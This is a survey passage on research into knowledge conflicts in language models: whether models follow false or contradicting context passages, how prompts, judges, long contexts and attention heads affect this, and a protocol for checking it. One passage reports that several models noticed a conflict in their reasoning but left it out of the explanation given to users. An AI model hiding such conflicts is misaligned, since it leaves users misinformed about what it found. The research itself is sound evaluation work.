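Lai and Huang (2026) used this kind of check in *FutureBench*, with 3,629 questions about dated events. They asked each model every question without context and then with one of three passages: a true one, a false one and one that did not contain the answer. In the basic prompt, they told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge.

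When given a false passage, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer for 42.7% of events from before its training cutoff and 92.0% of events from after it. The models could answer at most 10% of the questions about later events correctly from memory. The higher rate therefore mostly shows how GPT-5.1 responds when it hasn't learned the correct answer, not a tendency to favor the passage over what it has learned.

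For the earlier events, prompting the models to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy led to more false answers. GPT-5.1's rate of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mainly because it declined to answer. Since GPT-5.1 did worse with both true and false passages, the prompt would have reduced its performance whatever share of the passages was true.

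The reason seems to be that the same prompt also told the model to base its answer primarily on the passage. Lai and Huang tested this on 902 recent events. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, and the rate was still 95.6% with the prompt that included the check. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two instructions.

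A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. For the earlier events, the verification prompt had turned 552 of GPT-5.1's correct answers into false ones, and the warning restored 546 of them. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. But a warning can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and with the same prompt, o4-mini still gave the false answer for 75.2% of the recent events.

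### Following the document and reporting the conflict

A model can also use a false document and tell the user that the document looks wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. The researchers wrote false documents about 86 questions in psychology, economics and health, and included only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

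On multiple-choice versions of these questions, the models mostly chose the document's answer. Across these and two older sets of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user.

The researchers also set more realistic tasks, such as writing an official leaflet from the document. The models nearly always pointed out very implausible false claims, but they pointed out the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to notice, only about 25% of the time. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. A test that records only which answer the model chose would not show this difference.

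The models themselves, not experts, rated plausibility. They also sometimes reported a conflict when the document was correct, so any count of warnings should be compared with the count for correct documents.

### How the task changes the right answer

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same facts and passages with different tasks. The model had to answer only from the passage in one task and only from its own knowledge in another, and it had to give both points of view in a third.

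GPT-5.2 sometimes used the passage when it should have ignored it, and sometimes used its memory when it should have followed the passage. When it had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible contradictions than for passages that agreed with its knowledge. A single score for context reliance would not show both kinds of error.

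Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to extract a sentence from the passage, and some models did slightly better with implausible passages. A good score on extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow its context when it has to draw a conclusion.

Repeating the passage several times made the models follow it more closely, which improved their answers when the passage was the right source. Repetition generally harmed answers from memory less than adding a written explanation of the contradiction did.

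*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also varied the instruction for 100 of its questions. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the document's answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned of errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the document's answer only 6% to 12% of the time, but Llama still gave it 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. Gemini had followed the false sentence in almost every conversation, but it could disregard it when told to.

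Much smaller changes in wording can matter too. Fouilhé and colleagues found that starting a prompt with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format could make up to a 95-percentage-point difference (80 in the paper's abstract) in how often a model gave its stored answer. A result from a single template may therefore not generalize to other prompts.

### When the judge has stored knowledge too

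Researchers often use a second language model to grade free-text answers, and its stored knowledge can distort the grades. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommends motor oil for toothache. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer, based on the passage, was yes. The tested model repeated the passage, including the harmful advice. The grader, GPT-4o, wrote that the response gave the expected answer but marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

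On 50 answers, GPT-4o and a human grader had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human graders had a kappa of 0.90.

The choice of judge can also change the measured size of an effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote texts from true or false structured data. Kimi K3, the judge that agreed best with human graders, rated the texts from false data 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the difference was three to four times as large.

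### Longer contexts

A model that follows a short passage may follow it less reliably when it is part of a long document. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025). For each model, they chose 300 questions that it always answered the same way. They then gave the model a passage that either agreed with this answer or contradicted it, and surrounded the passage with more and more irrelevant text.

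The models were always worse at following the passage when it contradicted their stored knowledge. The gap grew with the length of the text, to as much as ten points for Llama, as more of the answers came from memory. Irrelevant text may make the passage harder to find, which would leave the model with only its memory. The experiment doesn't separate this from a growing tendency to rely on stored knowledge, and both models are small and old by current standards.

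STRING, a method that changes how a model encodes large distances between tokens, helped the tested models find answers in long texts. But when the whole text was irrelevant, it made them more likely to pick a wrong answer from the text instead of relying on what they had learned in training.

Some questions require a model to use both its context and what it learned in training. Fu and colleagues hid a fact about an author's favourite thing in a long text and asked about "the person who wrote" a certain book, so the model had to recall the author before it could find the fact. Llama-3.1-8B scored almost 99% when it only had to find a hidden fact, but about 74% on this combined test when the text also included three random facts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored hardly any better on the combined test, while Qwen2.5-72B reached almost 99%. A standard search test can therefore overstate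 how well a model will combine the two sources.

### Attention heads that carry both answers

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same attention head can both retrieve stored facts and read the context. Earlier research had described separate heads for each task. This overlap makes it harder to judge a model by measuring the activity of its heads.

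They used Gemma-2b, a small open model, and questions about capitals. First they gave it a single sentence with a false capital and found the four attention heads whose removal most increased the probability of that false answer. These heads seemed to suppress the context's influence. Then they replaced the sentence with a coherent false passage and removed the same heads. For two of the four, the effect reversed. Removing one of these lowered the probability of the false answer by 0.17 and raised that of the stored answer by 0.09.

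Removing any one of several heads made the stored answer more likely, but removing more heads together did not always increase the effect. With a coherent false passage, the original model gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. This is probably because each removal changes the input to later layers, where other heads then behave differently.

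The researchers' own method, JuICE, works around this by running the model twice. It saves the outputs of selected attention heads in the first run and adds scaled copies of them in the second. It uses only heads that have the desired effect for several kinds of conflict, and can steer a model towards either its context or what it learned in training.

For someone checking a model, the result is a warning against labelling a head once and relying on that label later.

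### Misleading cues in a prompt's examples

A prompt's examples can also suggest the wrong rule, as in Tang and colleagues' 2023 experiment with film reviews.

Another early test flips the labels, so the examples mark positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. A model that learns from the examples should label a new positive review "negative". Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that small language models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while large ones could follow the flipped labels. Instruction tuning made models rely more on the usual meaning.

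Larger models followed the context more in this test, but the larger models tested by Longpre and colleagues and by Fouilhé and colleagues tended to keep more of their stored answers. Size alone therefore doesn't predict whether a model will use its context or its stored answers. A model that follows flipped labels can also still be misled by cues, because following the labels shows that it learns from the examples but not which of their features it uses.

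To test whether a model relies on a particular cue, one can add the cue to test inputs of every class and compare the model's answers under two prompts. In the first prompt, the cue appears only in examples with one label. In the second, it appears equally often with each label. For example, the task might be to find urgent messages, and the suspected cue might be an exclamation mark. The table shows invented results for messages that are not urgent.

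| Examples in the prompt | Called urgent, without the mark | Called urgent, with the mark | Effect of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only in urgent examples | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Mark equally common in both classes | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The mark still has an effect of 15 points when the examples give the model no reason to use it, so those 15 points probably come from an association in the weights. The other 45 points come from the examples. Balancing the examples would remove most of the problem in this case, but it would do little for a model in which the whole effect comes from the weights.

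### A checking procedure

These results suggest a version of the three-set protocol for models whose training data are unknown.

1. Decide what the model should do when a document contradicts its knowledge. The answer depends on the use, as the table below shows.
2. Ask every question without context, several times and in different words. Treat a fact as known only if the model gives the same correct answer each time.
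3. Write a true passage, a false passage and a passage without the answer for each question. Write the false one both as a single sentence and as a fluent text, since models may react differently to the two. Some questions should concern invented subjects or events after the training cutoff.
4. Use the real system prompt and documents of realistic length. Then vary the wording of the question, and test with and without an earlier answer in the conversation.
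5. Count refusals separately from other answers, and record whether the model mentions the conflict.
6. Compare a sample of the grades with those of a person, especially where the expected answer is false in the real world.

The second step can change the conclusion. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly without a passage, then follows a false passage on 60 of those and on 76 of the other 80. It follows the passage on 68% of all questions, but on only 50% of those it first answered correctly. With 120 questions, the standard error of that 50% is about 4.6 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two models would mean little.

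| Use | Right response to a passage that contradicts stored knowledge |
|---|---|
| Summarising or quoting a document | Report what the document states, even if it is wrong |
| Answering from a trusted and current record | Follow the record |
| Reasoning about a fictional or hypothetical case | Follow its premises |
| Answering a factual question with unchecked search results | Keep a well-established fact and mention the conflict |
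| Writing health advice from a document with a false claim | Correct the claim, or decline and explain why |

In the last two cases, a low rate of context reliance on false passages is good, as long as accuracy on true passages stays high.
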